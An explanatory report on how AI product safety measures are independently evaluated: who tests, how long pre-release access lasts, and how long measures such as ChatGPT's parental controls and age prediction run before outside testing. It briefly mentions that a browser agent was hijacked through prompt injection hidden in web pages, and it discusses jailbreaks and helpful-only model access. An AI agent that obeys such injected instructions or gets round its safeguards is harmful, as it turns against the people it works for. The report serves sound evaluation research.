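# Independent evaluation of safety measures in AI products, and how long they are in use before it happens

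## What counts as an independent evaluation of an AI safety measure?

A safety measure (some writers say "safety intervention") is a feature, filter, setting or rule that a company builds into an AI product, such as a chatbot or image generator, to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may show a crisis line number to someone who writes about suicide, or refuse to explain how to make a poison. Roughly, an evaluation of a safety measure is independent if someone other than the product's maker studies how well the measure works, and the maker does not set the terms of the study.

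The condition about terms is the hard one to meet. AI developers hold the models, the data and the usage records, so they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, said in a talk quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Her firm's business is outside testing, so she has a stake in the complaint.

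Saying that a safety measure "works" can also mean either that it does what its maker says or that people are safer because of it. A test can settle one of these questions without settling the other.

### The main kinds of measure

- Trained refusals, where the developer teaches the model itself to decline. Meta told Education Week (2025), a news outlet on US schools, that it trains its chatbots not to have age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers.
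- Filters, which screen what users type or what the product returns. ChatGPT cuts down on graphic content, viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay once a teenager's account has a link to a parent's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). (From the outside it is hard to tell a filter from a trained refusal.)
- Crisis messages, such as a hotline number for the user's own country.
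- Parental alerts, such as the text message that ChatGPT can send when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.
- Age estimation. In 2025 OpenAI was building software to predict whether a user is under 18, with teen settings as the fallback when the software is unsure.
- Break reminders, which interrupt a long session and suggest a pause.
- Labels on generated media, for example SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts into images from its models.

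Companies tend to release safety measures in bundles. OpenAI's parental controls, released in September 2025, combined alerts, content limits, quiet hours, and switches for voice, memory and image generation. If teenagers with linked accounts are later better off, that result alone will not show which part of the bundle helped.

### From an alert to a safer teenager

The parental alert is worth following closely, because it does nothing unless somebody outside the product reacts to it. By OpenAI's description, and with the last three steps added, the sequence runs like this:

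1. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. One sends an invitation and the other has to accept it.
2. Software detects signs in a conversation that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case and, if it sees acute distress, sends the parent an email, a text message and a push alert, unless the parent has opted out.
4. The parent reads the alert.
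5. The parent acts, on limited information, since OpenAI says it shares only what a parent needs to protect the teenager.
6. The teenager is safer than he or she would have been with no alert.

An output test examines what the product does. A researcher can open a teen account, link it to a "parent" account that she also holds, write as a fourteen-year-old in distress and wait for an alert on her phone. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, uses a similar method. Its testers adopt teen personas, use accounts registered to teenagers where they can, and often repeat a prompt because the same words can draw different replies. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures to meet the organization's minimum threshold, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

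Such a test can cover detection, review and sending, along with the delay between them. It can't show whether real parents read the message, what they do next or whether it helps, because no real parent takes part. Those questions require an outcome evaluation, which studies whether people come to less harm because the measure exists. An outcome evaluation needs real families and a comparison group of similar users without the measure, because a teenager who is fine a few days after a parent receives an alert might have been fine anyway.

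Some arithmetic shows how far the two kinds of result can drift apart. Treat the benefit as a product of shares, each one a share of the cases that got through the step before:

share helped = linked × detected × sent × read in time × acted on usefully

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20% of teenagers in danger have linked accounts, the software detects 95% of those cases, reviewers send an alert in 90% of the detected cases, parents read 80% of the alerts in time, and half of those parents do something that helps. Just under 7% of teenagers in danger would then be helped. Perfect detection would add less than half a percentage point. Doubling the share of linked accounts would add almost seven points, but an output test on linked accounts does not measure that share.

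The 20% figure should not be read as an estimate, but the linking step is a real gap. Parents who have not linked accounts with their teenagers get no notifications, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment of ChatGPT's teen mode. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, also from Common Sense Media, claims that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them, based mainly on experience with social media.

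The formula also leaves out harm. OpenAI concedes that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger. A parent may respond with anger. A teenager who knows about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot, or have the same conversation in a rival product with no alerts. If teenagers switch products, the measure could still send an alert for every disclosure a tester makes, and so pass every output test, while teenagers disclose less to the chatbot and are no safer. A study of only the families who received alerts would also miss this, because the teenagers who switched never triggered one.

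Conversely, a system that misses a third of clear disclosures falls far below Common Sense Media's threshold, but it might still do more good than having no system.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) distinguishes "base-level" evaluations, which examine a model's own properties before anyone builds it into a service, from evaluations of effects on people and society. The paper surveys only base-level evaluations, partly because developers control those properties and testers can often assess them without knowing how people will use the model. An output test of a parental alert falls between the two types because it examines a finished product, with its accounts and default settings, but not the people who use it.

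### Who pays, who opens the door, who picks the test, who publishes

Evaluations are usually labelled first-party if the maker conducts them and third-party if a body outside the maker's control does. These labels are useful but rather coarse. Reuel and colleagues found 20 sources in which a model developer reported results for its own model and for competitors' models, and they counted the competitors' results as third-party, even though a developer has a stake in how its competitors' models perform.

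*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition. It requires that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep going over time.

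Independence depends partly on who pays, because funding can bias a body of research even when no one cheats. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose methods or views already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, advance further in their careers and shape the field. In medicine, studies with funding from drug and device makers routinely report higher effectiveness than other studies. Hired evaluators face more direct pressure, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that they may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work.

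Independence depends partly on who controls access. Evaluators can often test a product's outputs without the company's permission, since anyone can open a chatbot account. But the company holds the records an outcome evaluation would need (how many alerts went out, how many parents opened them, what the teenager did afterwards on the product). Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that academics who relied on Facebook for data through the Social Science One programme waited almost two years for it, and discovered only after several papers that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. In twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who had authority over a test's design but did not control the infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

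An evaluation's independence depends partly on who chooses what to measure, because that choice can settle the result in advance. When X, then Twitter, studied notes that users attach to misleading posts, it measured the fall in engagement only after a note had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that most of the sharing had already happened by then, so a count over the post's whole life would have led to a very different conclusion. A company could similarly make a parental alert look more effective by reporting delivery only among linked accounts. Independence also depends on who controls the product during the study. While Meta was studying the 2020 US election with outside academics, it introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published work did not disclose at the time. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

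How independent an evaluation is depends partly on who decides whether to publish it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that one intervention had reduced hate speech. Facebook had presumably tried others over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper from the company on an intervention that failed. If a company publishes only its successes, readers cannot tell whether a measure worked or the result was due to chance.

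In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their evaluators were still arguing over what counts as an independent evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed editorial independence for outside assessors, but they sought strict control over what those assessors could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

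The answers to the four questions differ among the six main types of tester. The table shows the typical answers for each type, though individual testers vary.

| Tester | Who pays | Who controls access | Who chooses what to test | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Paid contractor | The company | The company, by contract | Both, by negotiation | The contractor, often within confidentiality terms |
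| Government institute | Taxpayers | The company, for anything not on public release | The institute, sometimes with partner institutes | The institute, within any agreement with the company |
| Campaign group | Donors, sometimes including industry | Nobody, for ordinary accounts | The group | The group |
| Journalists | The news outlet | Nobody, for ordinary accounts | The outlet | The outlet |
| Academics | Universities and grants, sometimes industry | Nobody for ordinary accounts; the company for user data | The researchers, unless the company must approve the design | The researchers and journals, unless a data agreement restricts them |

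Institutes in the same row can differ greatly. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by the international network of AI safety institutes, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

Campaign groups and journalists look best in the table, but their evaluations still need scrutiny. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to Associated Press' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI had no control over that work. But the group chose its own criteria for "dangerous", and because it campaigns against online harm, it has reasons to prefer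 an alarming number. AP's reporters checked the raw material by reviewing more than three hours of the conversations, but they did not do a second count of the dangerous responses.

Evaluators with ties to a company do not always rate its products favorably. Common Sense Media gets some of its funding from the industry it rates, and OpenAI consulted it on the parental controls, but it later rated ChatGPT "High Risk." Companies see its findings before publication and can correct facts, but they cannot approve or edit the text.

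### Three intervals that are easy to confuse

Reports that outsiders test AI "too late" or "too briefly" may refer to any of three different lengths of time.

The pre-release access window is the time outside evaluators have with a model before its launch. A longer window is better, since Kalkar and colleagues list very short turnaround times among the obstacles to confident outside assessment.

The time to first independent test is the number of days from the launch of a safety measure to the first published test of it by a third party. A longer time is worse because people are relying on the measure in the meantime.

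The evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. It shows how old the evidence is when the study is published.

In a hypothetical case, outside evaluators get a model for the last two weeks of February, and the company releases it on 1 March. On 1 June the company adds a parental alert. A university team tests the alert in August and publishes the first independent results on 1 December. The pre-release access window is 14 days, the time to first independent test is 183 days (1 June to 1 December), and the evaluation lag is 275 days (1 March to 1 December). The February evaluators could not test the alert because it did not exist yet.

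The wording of reports can be misleading on this point. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens describes a "pre-launch window" of testing from 13 July to 17 August 2026, during which the organisation seems to have tested the older version of ChatGPT as a baseline. The phrase suggests early access to the new mode, but the organisation wrote that August that it had not had a chance to test that mode.

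Companies use the evaluation lag to answer bad results, saying that the product has changed since it was tested. Meta responded to an unfavourable Common Sense Media report in November 2025 by saying that the testing predated "important updates" for teenagers. That reply is sometimes fair. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding applies only to the version and setting tested, and that evaluators should look again when the system changes. But a company that updates its product every few weeks can give the same reply to almost any study, and only another test can show whether the update fixed anything.

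If no outsider has tested a safety measure, the wait for its first independent test is still getting longer. An average over only the tested measures leaves out these cases, so it understates the wait.

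## How often do outsiders test the safety measures in AI products?

Nobody can say what share of the safety measures in AI products outsiders have tested, because there seems to be no public register of the measures that companies have released. To compile one, it would be hard to decide what counts as a single measure. OpenAI's parental controls could count as one measure or as half a dozen, and a filter that a company retrains every month could count once or many times.

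The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registers AI-based health tools, so researchers can calculate what proportion of them have a given feature. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only 9% of the registered tools have a plan for monitoring after release. A plan is much less than a test, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for crisis messages or teen modes, because no register lists them. Existing counts cover other things, such as model reports, AI agents, companies and published studies.

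### Who reports on AI models, and in how much detail

Reuel and colleagues gathered 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental cost. The scale ran as follows:

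- 0: no evaluation.
- 1: a vague mention, along the lines of "we check for this".
- 2: a concrete result, with little about the method.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party reports scored an average of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party sources, and the gap held on all seven topics. In the researchers' regression, the odds that a first-party report scored above any given level were roughly 9 to 106 times lower than the odds for a third-party source, depending on the topic (log-odds ratios of −2.22 to −4.66).

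The scale measures how fully a test is reported, and the researchers did not judge whether the tests were sound, so it can't show whether outsiders run better tests. A paper that describes a badly designed test in full gets a 3, while a company that runs a careful test but describes it in one vague sentence gets a 1.

The way the two samples were collected probably also widens the gap. Release reports entered the dataset regardless of content, so those with nothing on privacy lowered the privacy average. Third-party papers mostly entered because they came up in a search for evaluations on one of the topics, and a paper found by searching for privacy evaluations will rarely score 0 on privacy.

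The study's topics overlap little with safety measures. The closest of the seven is sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, but it concerns what a model produces, and a model may produce little hate speech whether or not it has a working filter. The study covered only base-level evaluations, so it could not include outcome evaluations. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations that developers run jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, because those deal with other dangers, such as biosecurity.

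The study found that third parties evaluated American models most and Chinese models next, and the researchers think popularity explains most of this. If safety measures follow the same pattern, a teen mode in a little-known companion app will get less scrutiny than the one in ChatGPT. Developers' own evaluations seem to depend on commercial and legal incentives. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

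### What companies disclose about outside tests

AI agents use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documents on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found documented third-party testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents, and placed the other four in neither group. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results.

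Missing information about testing is weaker evidence than confirmation that no tests took place. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves, and a developer may have commissioned tests and kept the results private. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The count can also miss tests that outsiders ran without an invitation. The researchers found no mention of third-party testing in the documents on Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. But security researchers showed in 2025 that they could hijack Comet with instructions hidden in web pages, an attack called prompt injection. So three in 30 is a fair measure of how often developers document outside testing, but the testing itself may be more common.

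Some disclosures give very little detail. HubSpot, which sells business software, discloses that the firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but does not describe the method or results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on safety measures. It scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Only some of the developers let third parties test their models before release. None published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce the developers' own tests of "mitigations", the safety measures built into a model after its main training. Even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, did not publish them.

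In practice, if a company says that its refusal training cuts harmful answers by 90%, nobody outside the company can rerun its test to check. Outsiders can run their own test, but if they get a worse figure, the company can say that they measured something else, and readers can't tell who is right.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues added 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also stopped disclosing facts that they had disclosed before. Scores were especially low for information on how people use the models (25% on average) and on the models' wider impact (29%), the sort of information an outcome evaluation would start from.

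The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2026 edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". No developer scored above a C+ overall, and the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Each grade combines technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so it doesn't show how many safety measures outsiders have tested.

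Developers' written promises about oversight are weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling catastrophic risks. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Independent oversight was largely absent, and seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, meaning they do not provide for even an in-house check. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

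Stelling and colleagues based these scores on written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They took their criteria from a scheme that one of them had helped to write, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where risk management has had decades to develop. The companies' frameworks deal with dangers like AI-assisted biological weapons, so a company could score 100% and still have no outside test of its age estimation.

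### Chatbots built for mental health

Makers of mental health chatbots often run studies with real users and involve clinicians, so they should be more likely than most developers to check routinely for harm. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, searched seven databases and search engines and found 21 eligible studies. Most of the chatbots had at least one technical safeguard. Developers had further trained 12 of them on selected data, such as therapy transcripts, and had constrained nine with written instructions.

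Only two of the 21 studies described a formal process for monitoring adverse events, the medical term for harm to participants during a study. None of the 21 defined what would count as an adverse event for a chatbot.

In the two exceptions, monitoring did find problems. In a trial of a generative version of Woebot, researchers logged every potential event from the app and from session notes. They recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. In the study of Therabot, clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's responses and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. These corrections give some indication of the chatbot's error rate, but users of a commercial product have no clinician checking the responses.

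Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This is a sensible way to protect participants, but it means researchers can learn little from these studies about whether crisis messages work for the people who need them. Testers can learn some of this by simulating users. When they sent simulated suicidal messages to a chatbot called HopeBot, it replied with generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

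Olisaeloka and colleagues warn that commercial products are under-represented in their review, and a company may monitor harm without describing the work in a journal. Most of the studies were also at an early stage of development or feasibility testing. The review covers purpose-built chatbots, so it leaves out people who talk to ChatGPT about their problems.

Two of 21 studies and three of 30 agents both come to about a tenth, and the FDA figure is 9%, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that about 10% of AI safety measures get a proper check. The review counted studies that monitored harm, usually without an outside evaluator. Staufer and colleagues counted agents whose developers had documented outside tests, and the FDA figure concerns plans.

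### How long evaluators get before release

Outside evaluators with pre-release access mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The main official guidance on timing is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators often get much less, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

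The table gives the access times that developers or evaluators have made public for models released in 2025 and early 2026. Most rows are taken second-hand from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the Substack writer miclchen, who collected them with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then spot-checked and corrected them. Anyone relying on a row should check it against the original source, listed in the last column. Many of these sources are system cards, which are developers' descriptions of a new model and its test results. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The figures in working days are approximate conversions.

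| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported | Working days | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week | 5 | Anthropic, cited by Charnock and colleagues |
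| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less | 5 at most | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attack testing | 5 | Anthropic's system card |
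| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | OpenAI's system card |

None of the testing periods reached 20 working days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 working days later, but METR's evaluation took three of those four weeks. The first four rows predate the Code, which came out in July 2025, so they show ordinary practice at the time, not a failure to follow guidance.

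The table can't show an industry average, because many developers that allowed outside testing never disclosed how long it lasted. It doesn't support a trend either, because different evaluators were doing different jobs. Some evidence suggests that testing time has been getting shorter. Several testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

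### What a week rules out

In a week, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try prompts and attacks they already have, which is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the supporting software a model needs for a long task, or rerun tests that failed.

Reruns matter because a faulty test can make a model look safe. Suppose a model has to find a flaw in software, but the testers' program misreads its answers, so the model scores close to zero. An evaluator with four weeks can read the logs, find the bug and repeat the test, but one with four days may have to publish the low score with a caveat or publish nothing.

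According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

A short window also limits how rare a failure the evaluators can detect. If they run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An evaluator that completes 60 long trials in a week without a failure can rule out failure rates above 5%. Four weeks at the same pace, still without a failure, would give 240 trials and lower the limit to 1.25%. Both limits are high for a product that handles millions of conversations a day, where a failure in one conversation in 10,000 would still happen hundreds of times daily. Usage caps further reduce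 the number of trials evaluators can run. Testers told Axios that they often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model and quickly use up their quota.

Developers have reasons to keep testing windows short. A longer window can delay a release, and the developer's staff have to supervise the testing. The model may also change a lot over 20 working days, so the evaluators end up reporting on a version that nobody will use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that testing should move earlier, into training, because a badly behaved model could already do harm inside the company. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says windows are short because access is voluntary. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

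The pre-release tests that developers publicise mainly cover the underlying model, whereas crisis messages and teen modes are part of the finished product. The length of the testing window therefore matters little for consumer safety measures like these. An evaluator could spend all 20 days checking whether the model helps with biological weapons and learn nothing about whether a parent receives an alert.

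### Why results with and without safeguards both matter

Pre-release access can let evaluators test the model with its safety measures switched off, which they cannot do with an ordinary account. Without such a test, a good result is hard to interpret.

Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two chatbots and get 20 usable answers from each. The chatbots look equally safe. The testers then switch off the safeguards and repeat the requests. Chatbot A now gives 25 usable answers and chatbot B gives 600. The share of harmful answers that the safeguards stop is:

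share stopped = 1 − (harmful answers with safeguards ÷ harmful answers without)

A's safeguards block just 20% of harmful answers (1 − 20/25), while B's block about 97% (1 − 20/600). A looked safe only because its model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If the company later gives A a model as capable as B's and keeps the same safeguards, about 480 of the 600 harmful answers would get through.

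Reporting only the second test would overstate the risk to B's users, because the product they use gives 20 harmful answers, not 600. The 600 figure still matters if someone gets around the safeguards (a "jailbreak") or steals the model.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, made this kind of comparison on four models that were already old by 2026. They measured each model's knowledge with questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to set off its filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the mild questions, with 70–75% right, but o1 complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests while GPT-4o complied with half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than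 15%, but they had answered fewer of the mild questions correctly (55% and 45%).

A test of knowledge alone would have ranked o1 and GPT-4o as equals. If the researchers had tested only refusals, o1 would have looked level with Claude and Gemini, and the results would not have shown how much more it could reveal if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept. They also found that most companies at the time reported only one kind of result. Anthropic reported tests of versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models that seldom refuse, Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on, and OpenAI reported both kinds for o1.

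The same reasoning applies to milder measures. A chatbot's underlying model may suggest a crisis line on its own when a user mentions suicide. If the company then adds a pop-up with the same number, a tester who sees the number in 95% of such conversations can't tell how much of that is due to the pop-up. The tester would need the figure for the same model without the pop-up. If the product was already public, outsiders can get that figure only if somebody happened to run the test before the company added the pop-up.

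For a model that is not yet public, the developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and let them turn off the filters that screen prompts. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The developer takes on some risk, since a helpful-only model could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and leaked details of how to get past a filter would be useful to attackers. Bowen and colleagues propose giving this access to government institutes under strict security.

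## How long is a safety measure in use before it is tested?

Outsiders published a test of ChatGPT's parental controls within four days of their launch. ChatGPT's age prediction had been running for more than eight months before a structured test came out. Dated announcements and test reports give the wait for individual measures like these, but nobody can calculate a typical wait because there is no register of the measures that companies have released.

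The table covers seven measures, all from OpenAI. An organised test uses planned prompts or personas, whereas an informal test may be one person trying the measure out. A test with a comparison also runs the same prompts without the measure. The numbers in brackets are days since launch, and a dash means none of the tests for that row included a comparison.

| Measure | Launched | First test of any kind | First organised test | First test with a comparison |
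|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 (4), perhaps slightly earlier | 23 October 2025 (24) | – |
| Parental controls in Sora, OpenAI's video app | 30 September 2025 | 23 October 2025 (23) | 23 October 2025 (23) | – |
| Sora's block on downloading videos of other people's likenesses | 30 September 2025 at the earliest | 23 October 2025 (23 at most) | 23 October 2025 (23 at most) | – |
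| ChatGPT's age prediction | 20 January 2026, outside the EU | 7 October 2026 (260) | 7 October 2026 (260) | – |
| ChatGPT for Teens as a whole | 18 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) |
| Alerts to parents about eating disorders | 18 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) |
| Study Hours and homework reminders | 18 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) | 7 October 2026 (50) |

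None of these tests followed real families over time, so none of them is an outcome evaluation.

The launch dates come mainly from company announcements, such as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Common Sense Media (2025) published the organised tests of October 2025. It tested the other measures in its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which came out on 7 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

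The four-day figure comes from a podcast episode, Family IT Guy's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Are Broken By Design* (2025), in which one person tried the controls. A Washington Post writer also tried them in launch week, according to the Greek magazine LiFO, which retold his article without giving the exact day. Other early tests are hard to date. Zhu tested the controls for the Family Online Safety Institute using a simulated teen account (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*), but the published summary has no date. The waits in the table are therefore upper limits, since an earlier, little-noticed test would shorten them.

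### What makes up the wait

Common Sense Media published its evaluation of ChatGPT for Teens 50 days after the launch. Testing began on 25 August, a week after the launch, because OpenAI was switching the new features on gradually and the testers had to confirm that their accounts had them. Testing took 34 days. The remaining work before publication took nine days and included showing OpenAI a draft at some stage to check for factual errors.

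The organisation had the comparison ready at the same time only because it had already run the same prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August. Outsiders rarely know when a measure is coming, so they will often lack such a baseline.

Researchers can get around this by supplying the measure themselves. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. About half included an added instruction, based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s, saying that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that the chatbot should put the teenager's safety first. The other settings stayed the same, so the comparison is clean. But the study used developer interfaces and wrote its own instruction, so it tested an idea similar to ChatGPT's teen mode rather than teen mode itself, and it doesn't belong in the table.

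Age prediction was in use the longest before it was tested. Common Sense Media tested it when it returned to ChatGPT to assess the new teen mode, and covered both in the same assessment. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes earlier complaints from some adults that the system was treating them as teenagers. Complaints can show that a system makes mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate its error rate, because people it classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

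The waits in the table depend heavily on one organisation's schedule. Common Sense Media ran the first organised test in all seven rows. Three of the rows share both a launch date and a test date, so they are hardly independent observations. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the organisation's testing institute, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. If the organisation had run short of money or chosen a different product that autumn, several of the waits might have been much longer.

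Other companies' measures can be harder to date. In November 2025 Common Sense Media assessed how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handle teenagers' mental health, in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), and noted recent improvements in how the chatbots dealt with explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. Such improvements often come from retraining or a change to hidden instructions and have no launch date of their own, which leaves no start date for measuring how long they were in use before testing.

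Even an announced measure may launch on different dates in different regions. In January 2026 OpenAI said that age prediction would reach the EU "in the coming weeks", but according to Notebookcheck it was still not available there when ChatGPT for Teens launched in August. The 260 days are therefore about right for a family in Texas but not for one in Munich, where the count had not begun by August.

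### Why an average of the tested measures is too short

The table lists only measures that outsiders have tested, so an average of its waits would be too short. A small invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a company has released five measures:

- A had its first test after 20 days.
- B had its first test after 40 days.
- C had its first test after 60 days.
- D came out 30 days ago and has had no test.
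- E came out 365 days ago and has had no test.

The three tested measures were in use for an average of 40 days before they were tested. If outsiders published tests of D and E today, the average for all five would be (20 + 40 + 60 + 30 + 365) ÷ 5 = 103 days. If those tests are published later, the average will be higher, and if nobody ever tests E, there will be no average for all five.

If a company has released many measures recently, a list of completed tests will also contain too many short waits, because a measure released a month ago can be on the list only if it was tested within that month.

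Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps each patient in the calculation for as long as the researchers have observed that patient. For the five measures it works like this:

1. On day 20, outsiders test one of the five measures, so 80% remain untested.
2. D leaves the calculation after day 30, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it after that.
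3. On day 40, outsiders test one of the three measures still under observation. The untested share falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%.
4. On day 60, they test one of the remaining two, and the share falls to about 27%.

The untested share first drops below half on day 60, so the estimated median wait is 60 days. This method doesn't require a made-up test date for E, but it does assume that measures like D will be tested at about the same rate as older ones were at the same age. That would be wrong if, say, evaluators had recently lost their funding.

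Applying this to real AI products would also require launch dates for untested measures. The table includes only seven measures, all of them tested, so their median of 50 days isn't a reliable estimate of how long a safety measure is usually in use before it is tested.

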